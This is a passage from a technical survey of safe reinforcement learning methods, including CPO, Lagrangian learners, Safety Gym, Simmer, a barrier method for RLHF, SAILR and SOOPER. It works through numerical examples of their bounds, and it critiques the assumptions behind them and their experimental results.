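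$$\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_k}\big[D_{TV}\big]$$

to the cost, where *D_TV* (total variation) is another measure of the difference between two distributions. A standard inequality limits its average to √(δ/2) when the average KL divergence is at most δ. Multiplying this by 2 gives the √(2δ) in the bound.

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of ε is 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. The paper's experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the factor to about 5,600.

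A cart that touched a wall at every step forever would have a discounted cost of only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07. If the new policy's usual action in even one state makes a later collision unavoidable, ε can be close to 1, and the bound allows an excess of more than 1,000. The bound shrinks only with the square root of δ, so with ε = 0.1, reducing that excess from 140 to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller.

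The bound is so loose partly because the divergence limit applies to an average over states. Suppose the cart spends one step in 1,000 near a wall. If the policy changes only there, the divergence in that state can reach 10, enough to move the mean action by 4.5σ. With σ = 0.1, one update could reduce the mean braking force from 0.9 to 0.45, although the cart needs 0.8. The cost constraint should prevent this, but the cost of such weak braking would be estimated from a thousandth of the batch, in which the old policy almost never braked so weakly.

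The bound also applies only to the exact update, while the algorithm used in practice relies on the approximations and sample estimates described above. *Constrained Policy Optimization* also derives a stricter update, which adds a penalty for policy change to the predicted cost. If the first policy is feasible and every quantity in the calculation is exact, this update keeps all later policies within the cost limit. However, its steps are likely to be very small when γ is close to 1, so the experiments used CPO instead. The paper's claim to guarantee constraint satisfaction throughout training is therefore too strong for the algorithm it tested.

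### Lagrangian learners

The main alternative to CPO is a Lagrangian method, also called a primal-dual method. It subtracts a penalty from the reward, with a weight ν (the multiplier) that changes during training:

$$\nu_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \nu_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

The penalty multiplier rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under. OpenAI compares it to a fine for collisions that the designer raises until a self-driving car's accident rate is acceptable. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and the right value is 2. If the step size α is 0.01 and the cost stays 10 over budget, each update adds 0.1, so the multiplier takes 20 updates to reach 2, and the policies exceed the budget until then.

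The rule does limit the average cost over training. Each update raises ν by at least α times the excess, so adding up the updates gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\le\frac{\nu_T-\nu_0}{\alpha T}$$

A Lagrangian learner can come close to its cost budget on average even if many of its policies are unsafe. If the multiplier starts at 0 and ends at 2 after 1,000 updates, the average cost of the policies exceeds the budget by at most 0.2. But with a budget of 10, the first 100 policies could each have a cost of 30 and the remaining 900 a cost of 8, for an average of 10.2.

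CPO recalculates its multiplier at every update, so a penalty doesn't have to build up first. *Constrained Policy Optimization* compared the two methods on simulated robots, using the same divergence limit for both. In the Circle task, a robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. In the Gather task, it collects apples and has to avoid bombs. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and, in the Circle task only, a simple humanoid.

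CPO held the cost close to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task. The Lagrangian learner usually finished within the limit but often overshot or undershot it during training. In the ant's Circle task, its cost spiked around iteration 350, after about 35 million steps, when the ant learned to run. A long safe record therefore did not prevent a newly learned behaviour from raising the cost. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

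A fixed penalty was even harder to set. In the same ant task, a weight of 1 produced policies with enormous constraint costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward.

In all but one of these tasks, CPO constrained a tightened cost, which added the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps to the true cost. The comparison with the Lagrangian learner also used this tightened cost. In a separate test that measured the true cost, the tightening almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and CPO came close to satisfying the constraint without the tightening.

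The budgets were also generous for a real machine. In the Circle task, the ant incurred a cost of 1 for each step outside the strip, with a limit of 10 per run. A batch contained 200 runs of 500 steps, so a policy could meet the constraint and still spend 2,000 steps outside the strip before its next update.

CPO also needed tuning. For the larger robots, one setting of the cost-advantage estimator exaggerated the cost gradient and led the algorithm to take unsafe steps. A search over three values found a better one. On real hardware, each value, including the unsafe ones, would have required its own training run.

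### Falls into the water in AI Safety Gridworlds

In the CPO experiments, learners received a cost and used it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested how standard learners behave when safety information is available but their algorithms don't use it. In its island task, a robot moves one cell at a time towards a goal. Stepping into the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. At every step, the environment also provides the robot's distance to the nearest water cell, which the robot is supposed to keep above zero throughout learning.

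They trained A2C and Rainbow, an off-policy learner for discrete actions, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm has a way to use a side constraint, so both ignored the distance signal.

An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so a million steps contain at least 10,000 episodes. One hundred falls would be at most 1% of those episodes, but could still mean 100 broken robots. The published figures may also make the learners look better than they were, because Leike and colleagues ran 20 seeds and removed the worst-performing quarter after finding that A2C sometimes became unstable. Removing those runs makes the typical learning curve easier to read, but they are the most important ones for assessing safety.

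### Safety Gym and the reversal of CPO's result

Ray and colleagues built *Safety Gym* in 2019 to make measurements of safety during training comparable across studies. Researchers had previously used different tasks and scoring methods. *Constrained Policy Optimization*, for instance, compared learning curves by eye and favoured methods with fewer or smaller spikes in cost.

The benchmark has 18 environments. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push an object in a cluttered space, and it incurs a cost when it does something unsafe, such as running into the clutter. There are three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo") and two levels of difficulty. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the learner can't memorise one safe route.

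Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's reward and cost, along with the average cost over all of training, which they call the cost rate. None of these metrics describes the first policy, so a designer who starts with a safe policy would want to measure it separately.

OpenAI tested PPO, TRPO (trust region policy optimization, CPO's unconstrained predecessor), Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO in Safety Gym. The unconstrained learners often behaved unsafely in pursuit of reward, which confirmed that the tasks involve a conflict between reward and safety. CPO performed poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods. OpenAI described this as overturning a previous result in the field. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both the CPO and Safety Gym papers.

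CPO's approximations are a plausible explanation. Suppose the straight-line approximation is slightly wrong, so each update adds 3 more to the cost than CPO predicts. With a limit of 10, the cost settles at 13, where CPO plans a reduction of 3 at each update and the error cancels it. A Lagrangian learner would keep raising its penalty until the measured cost came down. On the simpler tasks of 2017, the error may have been small enough for the tightened cost to hide it.

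The comparison dates from 2019 and covers particular implementations on particular tasks, so it doesn't settle which approach is better today. But it shows that a theoretical bound on each update is a poor guide to which learner will stay closer to its safety limit.

The cost rate falls as training gets longer, even if the early damage stays the same. If a cart touches a wall 10,000 times in its first 100,000 steps and then never touches it again, its cost rate falls from 0.1 at step 100,000 to 0.001 at step 10 million. For real equipment, the total number of contacts would be more useful than the rate.

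The cost rate also doesn't show how violations cluster. A cart that brushes a wall 100 separate times has the same cost rate as one that presses against it for 100 steps in a row, but only the second is likely to overheat its motor. Recording the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode would distinguish the two. This measure would be a useful addition to the cost rate but a poor replacement for it, since it misses frequent brief collisions.

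### Starting with a strict budget

CPO and the Lagrangian methods normally keep the same budget throughout training. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) propose Simmer, a method that starts with a strict budget and gradually loosens it. They had observed that learners with smaller budgets usually had smaller bursts of cost during training. They hypothesize that a policy quickly learns to avoid extremely unsafe actions under a strict budget and can then use a looser one more carefully.

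The policy also receives its remaining budget as part of the state. Sootla and colleagues illustrate why with two routes through a hazardous area, both short enough to be safe. The routes cross, and a robot that switches routes there may spend too long in the hazard. The robot can't tell from its position at the crossing how much of the budget it has used. If its state includes the remaining budget, it can choose a continuation that stays within that budget.

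One version of Simmer adjusts the budget with a proportional-integral controller, a standard tool in control engineering:

$$d_{k+1}=d_k+\text{clip}\Big(K_p e_k+K_i\sum_{i\le k}e_i,\ -\Delta,\ \Delta\Big),\qquad e_k=d_k^{\text{ref}}-\hat J_C(\pi_k)$$

Here *d*^ref is the scheduled budget, and *e* is that budget minus the measured cost. The learner gets a larger budget when its cost has been below schedule and a smaller one when its cost has been above. The sum makes the controller respond to past errors as well as the latest one, and Δ limits how fast the budget can change.

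Sootla and colleagues report that this scheduling can reduce violations during training, but, like Yang and colleagues, they don't expect a learner with no model of its environment to avoid them all. A strict initial budget therefore can't replace a safe starting policy. If the first policy uses 20 and the budget is 2, the learner is over budget from its first step, and the schedule can only influence how quickly it improves. The method also assumes the task is solvable under every budget in the schedule.

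### Keeping perturbed policies feasible as well

CPO's updates can produce an unsafe policy, but the algorithm runs only one policy at a time. Some other methods run extra policies just to gather information. They make small random changes to the actor's weights, run the changed policies, and compare the results to find which changes help. Running a changed policy can cause harm even if the current policy is safe. A limit on action noise doesn't prevent this, because one change to the weights affects the actions in many states.

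*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy that runs during training, including these test policies, to satisfy the constraints. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgments of a model's outputs replace a numerical reward. The policy should be as helpful as possible while its expected harmlessness stays above a threshold. The constraint margin is the amount by which expected harmlessness exceeds that threshold.

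Their method maximises helpfulness plus a logarithmic barrier:

$$V_r(\theta)+\eta\sum_{i=1}^m\log\alpha_i(\theta)$$

*V_r* is expected helpfulness, and α_i is the margin of the *i*-th of *m* constraints. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a margin approaches zero. The gradient weights each constraint's slope by η/α_i. With η = 0.1, this weight rises from 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 to 10 at a margin of 0.01, so the push away from the boundary grows as the policy gets closer. CPO has no such push and lets the cost rise to the limit.

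Each iteration has three parts:

1. The current policy produces a set of responses, and evaluators judge whether each one is harmless. The algorithm estimates the margins from these answers and subtracts an allowance for error.
2. The algorithm moves the weights a distance μ in many random directions, runs each changed policy, and asks evaluators to compare its response with the current policy's. It converts the share of votes into a difference in value. In the standard model of such choices, for example, 73% of votes correspond to a difference of 1. It estimates the gradients from these differences.
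3. It updates the weights with a step short enough to keep every margin positive.

In the second part, the two responses in a comparison share the same random numbers, so they differ only from the point where the changed policy picks a different action. This removes much of the noise. Each comparison also uses its own random direction. Earlier methods used one direction per iteration. That gives the right gradient on average, but a single estimate can be far off and isn't enough to establish that a particular update is safe.

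For the update, let α be the cautious estimate of a margin, β an upper limit on how fast it can change along the step, and *M* a limit on the curvature. A step of length *s* reduces the margin by at most β*s* + *Ms*²/2. The algorithm therefore requires

$$s\le\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{M\alpha}+2\beta}$$

which keeps the loss below α/2. With β = *M* = 1, the longest step is 0.15 at a margin of 0.4 and 0.018 at a margin of 0.04.

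Repeated halving could still bring a margin arbitrarily close to zero. The proof rules this out by showing that the barrier's push takes over near the boundary, so that no margin ever falls below a floor of *c*η, where *c* is a constant. The size of the test changes follows from this floor. If moving the weights by μ changes a margin by at most *L*μ, then choosing

$$\mu\le\frac{c\eta}{2L}$$

leaves every test policy with a margin of at least *c*η/2. Only the update adapts to the current margin. The algorithm fixes μ in advance, so it can't make larger and more informative changes when the policy is far from the boundary.

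### What the proof assumes and what the runs showed

The result holds with high probability under several assumptions. The designer must know an initial policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin, such as a language model fine-tuned on good examples. A small change in the weights must not change the action probabilities abruptly. The evaluators' answers must follow a known formula. Close to a boundary, there must always be a direction that improves all the nearly violated constraints at once. There must also be enough responses and evaluators for accurate estimates.

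The constraint itself is an average, as in CPO. A feasible policy can still produce a very harmful response now and then.

The theoretical floor is also extremely low when there are several constraints. The constant is

$$c=\frac32\Big(\frac{\ell}{18\,m\,L}\Big)^m$$

where ℓ measures how strongly the escape direction improves the constraints and is at most *L*. In the most favourable case (ℓ = *L*), *c* is 0.083 for one constraint but about 0.00001 for three. With η = 0.1, three constraints give a guaranteed margin of one millionth, and μ has to be small enough to preserve half of it. Such tiny changes produce differences that evaluators can hardly detect, so the method needs a great many judgments.

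Chen and colleagues first tested the method on a small artificial problem with six states, three actions and three constraints, using simulated evaluators and ten seeds. They compared it with a Lagrangian method that also perturbs the weights. The second experiment used a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with three seeds. They froze the model and trained an adapter with eight parameters, using two existing scoring models to simulate the human judgments.

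| Test | Lagrangian: unsafe policies | Lagrangian: worst margin | Barrier: unsafe policies | Barrier: worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem, low noise | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0% | +0.052 |
| Artificial problem, high noise | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0% | +0.048 |
| Language model | 43.5% | −0.51 | 0% | +0.025 |

The barrier method's worst margin includes the test policies for the artificial problem but only the main sequence of policies for the language model, though none of the language model's test policies was unsafe either. The barrier method raised the language model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the Lagrangian method reached 2.94. The Lagrangian method's feasible policies averaged 2.86, so part of its advantage didn't depend on breaking the constraint.

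These results are good evidence that the method stays safe on small problems, but the proof doesn't explain them. The artificial problem ran for 2,000 iterations, so a meaningful guarantee for the whole run needs a failure probability below 1/2,000 per iteration. With the 2,048 responses per iteration of the low-noise test, the theorem's formula then gives an allowance for error of at least 0.67. The starting policy's margins were 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26. Subtracting the allowance would make all three negative, so the algorithm couldn't take its first step. The runs must have used smaller allowances than the theorem requires.

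The method also needs far more judgments than people could supply. In the language-model test, 256 simulated evaluators judged the harmlessness of 1,024 responses in each of 300 iterations. Training eight parameters therefore took about 79 million judgments, not counting comparisons. In theory, halving the permitted error multiplies the leading term in the number of judgments by 256.

The barrier method's guarantee doesn't extend to DDPG. The method has no critic whose slope could mislead the actor, and it estimates every gradient from new runs instead of a replay buffer. Its smoothness assumption concerns the logarithm of each action's probability, and a deterministic actor doesn't assign such probabilities. A designer could still limit changes to DDPG's weights according to the remaining margin, but would need a new proof and a way to measure that margin on the machine.

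## Falling back on the safe policy during training: SAILR and SOOPER

A designer can keep a copy of the safe starting policy as a fallback policy and give it control during training whenever the learner's next action looks too risky. Updates to the learner never alter the fallback policy, so the machine can stay safe even if a misleading critic leads the learner to propose bad actions.

This works only if the switch happens early enough. Suppose the cart is 0.33 from the wall and moving towards it at speed 0.8. If the fallback policy brakes at full force, the cart needs a distance of 0.32 to stop. If the learner coasts for one more step of 0.05 time units, the gap shrinks to 0.29 and the fallback policy can no longer prevent the collision. The designer therefore needs to predict what would happen if the learner took its next action and the fallback policy acted from then on.

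### Screening actions with a pessimistic critic

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) screened the learner's actions by predicted risk but used no fallback policy. They trained a critic, *Q_C*, to estimate the probability that an action leads to a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling. The learner draws an action from its policy and executes it if the predicted risk is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it executes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

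To make the critic err on the side of caution, they reversed the sign of the penalty in conservative Q-learning, the offline method that gives low values to unfamiliar actions. The critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\text{buffer}}[Q_C(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\text{buffer}}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y_C)^2\big]$$

where *y_C* is the usual critic target, computed from failures instead of rewards. The first part raises the predicted risk of actions that the current policy favours and lowers that of actions in the replay buffer.

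This caution holds on average but not for every action. If the critic could fit each action separately, setting the derivative to zero would give

$$Q_C(s,a)=y_C+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where β is the action's frequency in the buffer. With α = 0.5, the value in the experiments, an action that the policy takes twice as often as the buffer has its risk overstated by 0.5. An action that the policy takes half as often has its risk understated by 0.25. Picking the lowest of 100 predictions favours the understated ones. A neural network would smooth out some of these differences, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

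Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks with four seeds each: two navigation tasks with traps, two in which a robot arm pushes a block, and one with a walking robot. The method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. Even with the permitted failure probability set to zero, quite a few failures occurred early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. Average failures dropped below the specified threshold after about 500 episodes.

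The paper also proves a bound on the failure probability after each update, which resembles CPO's bound except that the critic's overestimate lowers it. With the paper's settings (γ = 0.99 and a divergence limit of 0.01), the average overestimate would have to be 14 times the new policy's largest expected cost advantage to cancel the excess that CPO's bound allows. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that a critic with a very large overestimate might reject every action, so the machine would never move. The limit of 100 draws avoids this, but they acknowledge that it breaks the guarantee early in training.

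Redrawing actions from the learner's own policy can also fail to produce a safe one. Suppose the cart needs a braking force of at least 0.8, and the learner's forces have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The required force is six standard deviations above the mean, so even a perfectly accurate critic would almost never have a sufficient force to select from 100 draws. A fallback policy could brake at full force immediately.

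### Comparing each action with the fallback policy

SAILR (Safe Advantage-based Intervention for Learning policies with Reinforcement) has such a policy. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, start from an estimate *F*(*s*, *a*) of the discounted probability of failure if the machine takes action *a* now and the fallback policy acts afterwards. The fallback policy takes over if

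$$F(s,a)-F(s,\text{fallback})>\eta$$

The second term is the failure probability if the fallback policy acts immediately, and η is a threshold. For example, if the two probabilities are 0.05 and 0.02, the difference of 0.03 triggers an intervention when η is 0 but not when η is 0.08.

Wagener and colleagues compare the two probabilities because a limit on *F* alone can be too cautious. If the cart is moving so fast that even full braking cannot prevent a collision, every action has a failure probability near 1, and a fixed limit would block them all without making the cart safer. The difference between the two probabilities is close to zero in this case, so SAILR lets the learner act.

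The learner must also be trained to avoid interventions, because SAILR removes the fallback policy after training. For the learner, an episode ends with a fixed penalty at the first intervention, while the real machine continues under the fallback policy. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on these shortened episodes, so SAILR doesn't need the adjustable cost penalty of a Lagrangian method. Wagener and colleagues used PPO.

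A fixed penalty works reliably only if the learner always has at least one action that doesn't trigger an intervention. Suppose a step into a dead end earns a reward of 1, and the rule blocks every action there. With a penalty of −1 and a discount factor of 0.99, entering the dead end is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If the alternative is worth 0, the learner prefers the dead end. The fallback policy prevents harm during training, but the final policy runs without interventions and still enters the dangerous dead end. SAILR's comparison avoids this problem because it never blocks an action that is at least as safe as the fallback policy's choice.

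### SAILR's results and its bound

Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR with CPO, a Lagrangian learner and a version of Conservative Safety Critics on two simulated robots. The first was a point robot doing a simplified version of the Circle task from the CPO experiments. The second was a two-legged "half-cheetah" that earned reward for running forward but had to keep one of its links at a height between 0.4 and 1. They ran 10 seeds for the point robot and 8 for the half-cheetah. On both robots, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the other methods, and its final policies earned competitive rewards.

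SAILR had information that the other methods had to learn from experience. One version of the point robot's *F* came from ten million state-action pairs, each followed by a simulated run of the fallback policy. Other versions used a model of the dynamics. The results are good evidence that a fallback policy combined with such information can prevent violations, but they do not show that SAILR would outperform methods given the same information.

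In one half-cheetah experiment, a simple rule intervened when a model predicted that the link would leave a slightly narrower height range at the next step. Training had no violations, but the final policy was consistently unsafe without the rule. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left the robot in states where every action was blocked, as in the dead end. The simulator also ended the episode at each intervention, which is impossible for a real robot in mid-fall. With a planner that looked 16 steps ahead, the final policy was consistently safe.

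A wrong model can also delay interventions. In another test, the point robot's mass was set to 0.5 in the model instead of 1. From its top speed of 2, with a braking force of 1, the real robot needs a distance of 2 to stop, but the model predicts 1. When the cost was 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, violations accumulated during training and the final policies became less safe. A cost that began to rise at a distance of 0.5 before the boundary greatly reduced the violations.

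SAILR's safety theorem limits the combined policy's discounted probability of failure to

$$F(s_0,\text{fallback})+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

where *s*₀ is the starting state and σ allows for errors that make *F* too optimistic. If σ and η are both zero, the machine is at least as safe as the estimate for the fallback policy. The neural-network version for the point robot used η = 0.08 and γ = 0.99, which adds 8 to the bound. The planner for the half-cheetah used η = 0.2, which adds 20. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the theorem gives no protection at these settings, and the low violation counts are better evidence for them than the proof.

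### SOOPER's budget rule

SAILR judges each action separately, so many small increases in risk can add up. SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), the method of Wendl and colleagues, instead tracks the cost of the whole episode. The learner may act at step *t* only if

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)+\gamma^t\,\bar Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

The sum is the discounted cost so far, *d* is the safety budget, and *Q̄* is a pessimistic forecast of the cost if the machine takes this action and then follows the safe policy:

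$$\bar Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\lVert\sigma(s_k,a_k)\rVert\big)\Big]$$

SOOPER computes the forecast using a learned model of the machine, a set of neural networks trained to predict the next state. Here σ measures how much their predictions disagree. The networks tend to disagree more where they have little data, which raises the forecast. The weight λ determines how cautious the forecast is.

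The table gives an example with a budget of 10 and λ = 10. Its values are already discounted, and disagreement is summed over the forecast.

| Cost so far | Expected cost under the safe policy | Disagreement | Forecast | Cost so far plus forecast | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 9 | learner |
| 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 5 | 11 | safe policy |
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 5 | 6 | learner |

In the last row, the learner may take an action that the rule would block later in an episode with higher cost. Taking this action also lets the learner visit states the safe policy would avoid.

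The safety proof proceeds one step at a time. At the start, the safe policy alone would stay within the budget. After each learner action that passes the test, switching to the safe policy would still stay within the budget on average. The safe policy can therefore take over when an action fails the test without exceeding the budget on average. The proof assumes that the safe policy then keeps control until the end of the episode.

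SOOPER tests the action the learner has sampled, so the test covers the learner's exploration noise. Noise added after the test would go unchecked, as would noise added after a safety layer's correction.

### Practising in a learned model

Wendl and colleagues train the learner mainly on simulated episodes in the learned model, where crashes do no damage. A simulated episode ends as soon as the budget rule would switch to the safe policy. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would earn from that state onward.

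This final reward lets the learner compare its own return with what the safe policy would earn, which SAILR's fixed penalty doesn't reflect. Suppose the safe policy would earn another 20. If the learner can earn 30 without a handover, it does better to avoid one. If it can earn only 15, it does better to let the safe policy take over. With a fixed penalty of −1 for the handover, it would avoid the handover even in the second case and earn 15 instead of 20.

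Ending the simulated episodes gives the learner a signal that its actions trigger the fallback. In a cart-pole task and a race-car task, costs remained high without this signal. Adding it reduced costs, and the learner relied on the safe policy less and less.

The learner also receives a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree. Data from those states can reduce the disagreement and so make the rule less restrictive. In the first two rows of the table, the expected cost is the same, but the rule blocks the action when the disagreement is 0.3 and permits it when the disagreement is 0.1. The learner needs the bonus because the best policy may lie outside the set the rule permits at first, and the actions that lead to it may not look rewarding. In the cart-pole task, a medium-sized bonus worked best, because a small one left the permitted set too narrow and a large one made the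 learner spend too much time exploring.

Many earlier methods first explore without regard to reward and then look for a good policy. SOOPER does both at once, which allows a bound on the total reward lost during training compared with the best safe policy. Over *N* episodes, the loss grows at most in proportion to

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$$

where Γ measures how much the model can still learn from the data and itself depends on *N*. The average loss per episode provably shrinks to zero only if Γ grows slowly. If it grew as fast as the seventh root of *N*, the bound would grow in proportion to *N*, and the theorem would not guarantee any improvement.

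### Learners that start from the same safe policy

Wendl and colleagues tested whether a safe start is enough by giving the same safe policy to SOOPER, SAILR, a Lagrangian learner and CRPO. CRPO improves reward while the cost is acceptable and otherwise reduces the cost. All four used the same kind of learned model. The safe policy was trained in a simulator whose dynamics differed from the test environment's. For the race car, for example, the simulator left out the interaction between the tyres and the ground.

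In five simulated tasks with five seeds each, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training. The other methods started from the same policy but did not always stay within the budget, so starting from a safe policy was not enough on its own. SOOPER improved reward at least as much as the methods that did meet the budget.

Another experiment combined CRPO with SOOPER's budget rule. Training was safe in every task, but it was slower than with SOOPER and reached lower rewards. This suggests that the budget rule keeps training safe and that SOOPER's way of training the policy mainly improves the reward.

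The safe start does have a separate benefit. In a navigation task, the researchers halved the radius of the goal from 0.3 to 0.15, which made it harder to find. They then compared different uses of a policy trained on the larger goal:

| Learner starts from | Fallback policy | Result within 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| policy for the larger goal | the same policy | learned fastest |
| policy for the larger goal | braking only | met the constraint but learned more slowly |
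| random weights | policy for the larger goal | did not converge |
| random weights | braking only | did not converge |

The fallback policy mainly limits cost, while the starting weights help the learner find the goal. A designer with a good safe policy should therefore use it both as the fallback and to initialize the learner. A fallback policy that can do the task also leaves the machine somewhere useful, whereas braking only stops it.

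SOOPER also met its constraints in tests with other kinds of input and other sources for the safe policy. In one, it learned to swing up a pole on a cart from three consecutive 64 × 64 greyscale images and performed nearly as well as possible. In another, Wendl and colleagues trained the safe policy on 2 million recorded transitions from a Safety Gym navigation task, and SOOPER outperformed all the baselines.

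The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its controls and in the motion-capture system that tracked it. The safe policy was trained in a simulator. Across five seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward while the measured cost stayed within the constraint throughout training. In a second experiment, the safe policy was trained on 25,000 real transitions, about ten minutes of data, and SOOPER again improved on it within the constraint. However, the researchers had collected those transitions with the simulator-trained policy, so the second experiment still depended on that policy.

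The car could sometimes hit a tyre and still meet the constraint. The cost of a collision was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so hitting a tyre at half the speed incurred a quarter of the cost. This is sensible if damage rises with impact energy, but it would be unsuitable if the obstacle were a person's foot.

In most experiments, Wendl and colleagues averaged each policy's cost over 128 trajectories and recorded the highest average during training, so a single trajectory with a very high cost could go unnoticed. However, they didn't discount these costs, which makes the test stricter than the constraint in the theorem.

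### What SOOPER's guarantee requires

Under demanding assumptions, SOOPER's theorem guarantees with high probability that the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. This is a stronger guarantee than the one for the version of CPO that Achiam et al. ran, because SOOPER checks actions before the machine executes them.

First, the safe policy has to meet the budget under every model that the designer initially considers plausible, and the real machine must be among those models. Wendl and colleagues also assume that, from every state, the safe policy uses no more of the budget on average than the best policy that meets the constraint. This is hard to ensure because the learner can take the machine to states that the safe policy never reaches on its own. A safe policy that always drives slowly, for example, may never have learned to brake from high speed, which it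 has to do when a faster learner hands over control. The forecast should detect this problem if the networks disagree about what happens at high speed, but not if they agree on a wrong answer.

On a harder navigation task, SOOPER performed well with three safe policies that differed in caution and initial reward. This shows that the safe policy doesn't need to be good at the task. All three policies were sufficiently cautious, however, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the policy is unsafe.

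The theorem also requires the model's uncertainty to be well calibrated, meaning that the expected next state lies within the model's predicted range for every state and action. The proof shows how such a model learns, assuming the dynamics are smooth with known constants. The practical version trains several neural networks and estimates uncertainty from how much they disagree. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in their experiments, but networks trained on the same data can share an error. For example, if all the recordings come from a dry track, the networks may wrongly agree that the car will stop in time on a wet one.

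The weight on the disagreement has to be large enough as well. The theorem sets it to

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}$$

where *n* is the number of state variables, β is the calibration factor, σ_noise is the standard deviation of the machine's random disturbances, and *C̄* depends on the largest possible cost and the model's smoothness. With *C̄* = 1, γ = 0.99, *n* = 4, β = 1 and noise of 0.1, λ is about 3,000. A total disagreement of just 0.0034 would then add 10 to the forecast and use up the whole budget in the earlier example. The learner could hardly act until the model was extremely accurate. Wendl and colleagues treated λ as an adjustable setting in a cart-pole experiment and found that higher values made constraint satisfaction more reliable without much loss of reward. A run with a smaller λ than the formula requires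 may well be safe, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The SOOPER experiments also broke the theorem's assumption of Gaussian noise by adding uniform noise of up to 0.25 to every action, where actions range from −1 to 1. The safe policies had trained without this noise, but SOOPER still stayed within its constraints in all five simulated tasks. This is encouraging for machines with imprecise motors, provided the safe policy has enough margin to absorb the error.

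Even if every assumption holds, the budget limits only the average cost, as in CPO. Suppose the cost so far is 6, the budget is 10 and there is no model uncertainty. The rule then permits an action with a 1% chance of a further cost of 300 and no further cost otherwise, because the expected further cost is 3, which brings the expected total to 9.

Discounting also weakens the rule late in an episode. Suppose the cart has a discounted cost of 5 by step 300, and its next action would pin it against a wall permanently, at a cost of 1 per step. The forecast cost from that moment is 100, but with γ = 0.99, discounting from the start of the episode reduces it to 4.9. The total is 9.9, just under the budget, so the learner may take the action. A designer who cares equally about early and late collisions would need to track undiscounted costs over a fixed episode length and have a proof for that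 case.

The guarantee also depends on resets. Each episode begins with its full budget, in a state from which the safe policy can stay within that budget. Someone has to return the race car to such a state after each run, and a machine that operates continuously may never be reset. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to learn without resets and how to handle constraints that must hold with high probability in particular states.
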